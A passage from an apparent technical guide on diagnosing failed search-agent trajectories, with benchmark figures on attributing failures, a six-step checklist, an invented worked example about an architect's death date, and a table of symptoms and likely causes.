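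Finding *where* a run went wrong is much harder. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems, and people marked the agent and step responsible for each. The best automatic method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step only 14.2%. In *TRAIL*, a model acting as judge had to give both the type and the location of every error in 148 trajectories. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, scored 11%.

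Those judges are more than a year old, and current models are probably better, but the choice of judge still affects scores. Anthropic notes that changing the judge on DRACO, a test of research reports, can shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the ranking of the systems. A judge is therefore more useful for comparing two versions of an agent than for measuring how often a particular fault occurs. Before relying on a judge's labels, a developer should label 50 to 100 trajectories by hand and check how well the judge agrees with them on each kind of failure.

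### Diagnosing one failed trajectory

The first thing to check is whether the agent really failed. In earlier DRACO tests, Claude models at high effort sometimes left out the tags around their final report, and complete reports scored as empty. If the answer is truly wrong, six questions narrow down the cause:

1. **Was the tool visible?** Read the text that the model received, not the code that was supposed to produce it. The template may have dropped the definition, or the harness may not have loaded it yet.
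2. **Was the call valid?** Compare the model's raw reply with the call that the harness ran. A reply that contains a call but has no matching result points to the parser.
3. **Did any result contain the answer?** Search the saved results for the correct answer and its variants. If it never appears, look at the queries and the index. If it does, the problem came later.
4. **Could the agent have answered earlier?** Cut a copy of the history after each result and ask the model to answer without searching, as Luo did with Search-R1.
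5. **Did it repeat itself?** Compare the results as well as the calls.
6. **Did the answer match the evidence?** Find the sentence that supports it, and check that the sentence is about the right person, place and date.

Here is an invented failure on the library question, where the correct answer is 1943:

```text
1  search(query="Tarn Street Library architect")    → "... a design by Edith Marlowe"
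2  search(keywords="Edith Marlowe architect died")  → error: "query" is missing
3  search(query="Edith Marlowe architect died")     → "Edith Marlowe (1868–1943), architect"
4  search(query="Edith Marlowe year of death")      → "Edith Marlowe (1901–1977), novelist"
5  search(query="when did Edith Marlowe die")       → "Edith Marlowe (1901–1977), novelist"
answer: 1977
```

The prompt contained the tool definition, so the agent could see the tool. The second call was invalid because it used the wrong argument name. This produced the only error message in the record, but it didn't cause the failure, since the agent corrected the call at once and lost only one round.

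The third result contains the answer. Suppose the developer cuts the history there and asks for an answer ten times, and the model writes "1943" nine times, but only three times out of ten with the full history. The agent could have answered earlier, and the last two searches made it less likely to answer correctly. Both searches left out the word "architect" and returned the same extract about the novelist. The final answer matches that extract but not the person in the question.

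A rule to stop once a result gives the architect's dates might help, as might an instruction to check whose dates a result gives. The developer can replay the trajectory from the third result with each change. The developer then needs to test the better one on the whole set of questions, running each question several times, because a stricter stopping rule could cut off useful searches on other questions.

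| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| No search at all | The tool is missing from the prompt, or the model trusted its memory | Read the prompt as sent, then tell the model to search |
| A call in the reply but no result | The harness didn't recognise the format | Run the raw reply through the parser |
| No result contains the answer | Poor queries, or no such page in the index | Search the same index by hand |
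| The answer appears, but the agent keeps searching | A weak stopping rule, or the model overlooked the answer | Cut the history there and ask for an answer |
| The same results keep returning | Lost history, or reworded queries | Check whether the earlier call is still in the context |
| The answer contradicts the evidence | Misreading, or too much irrelevant text | Give the model only the relevant extract |
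| The same question succeeds only sometimes | An unstable decision early in the run | Find where good and bad attempts first differ |
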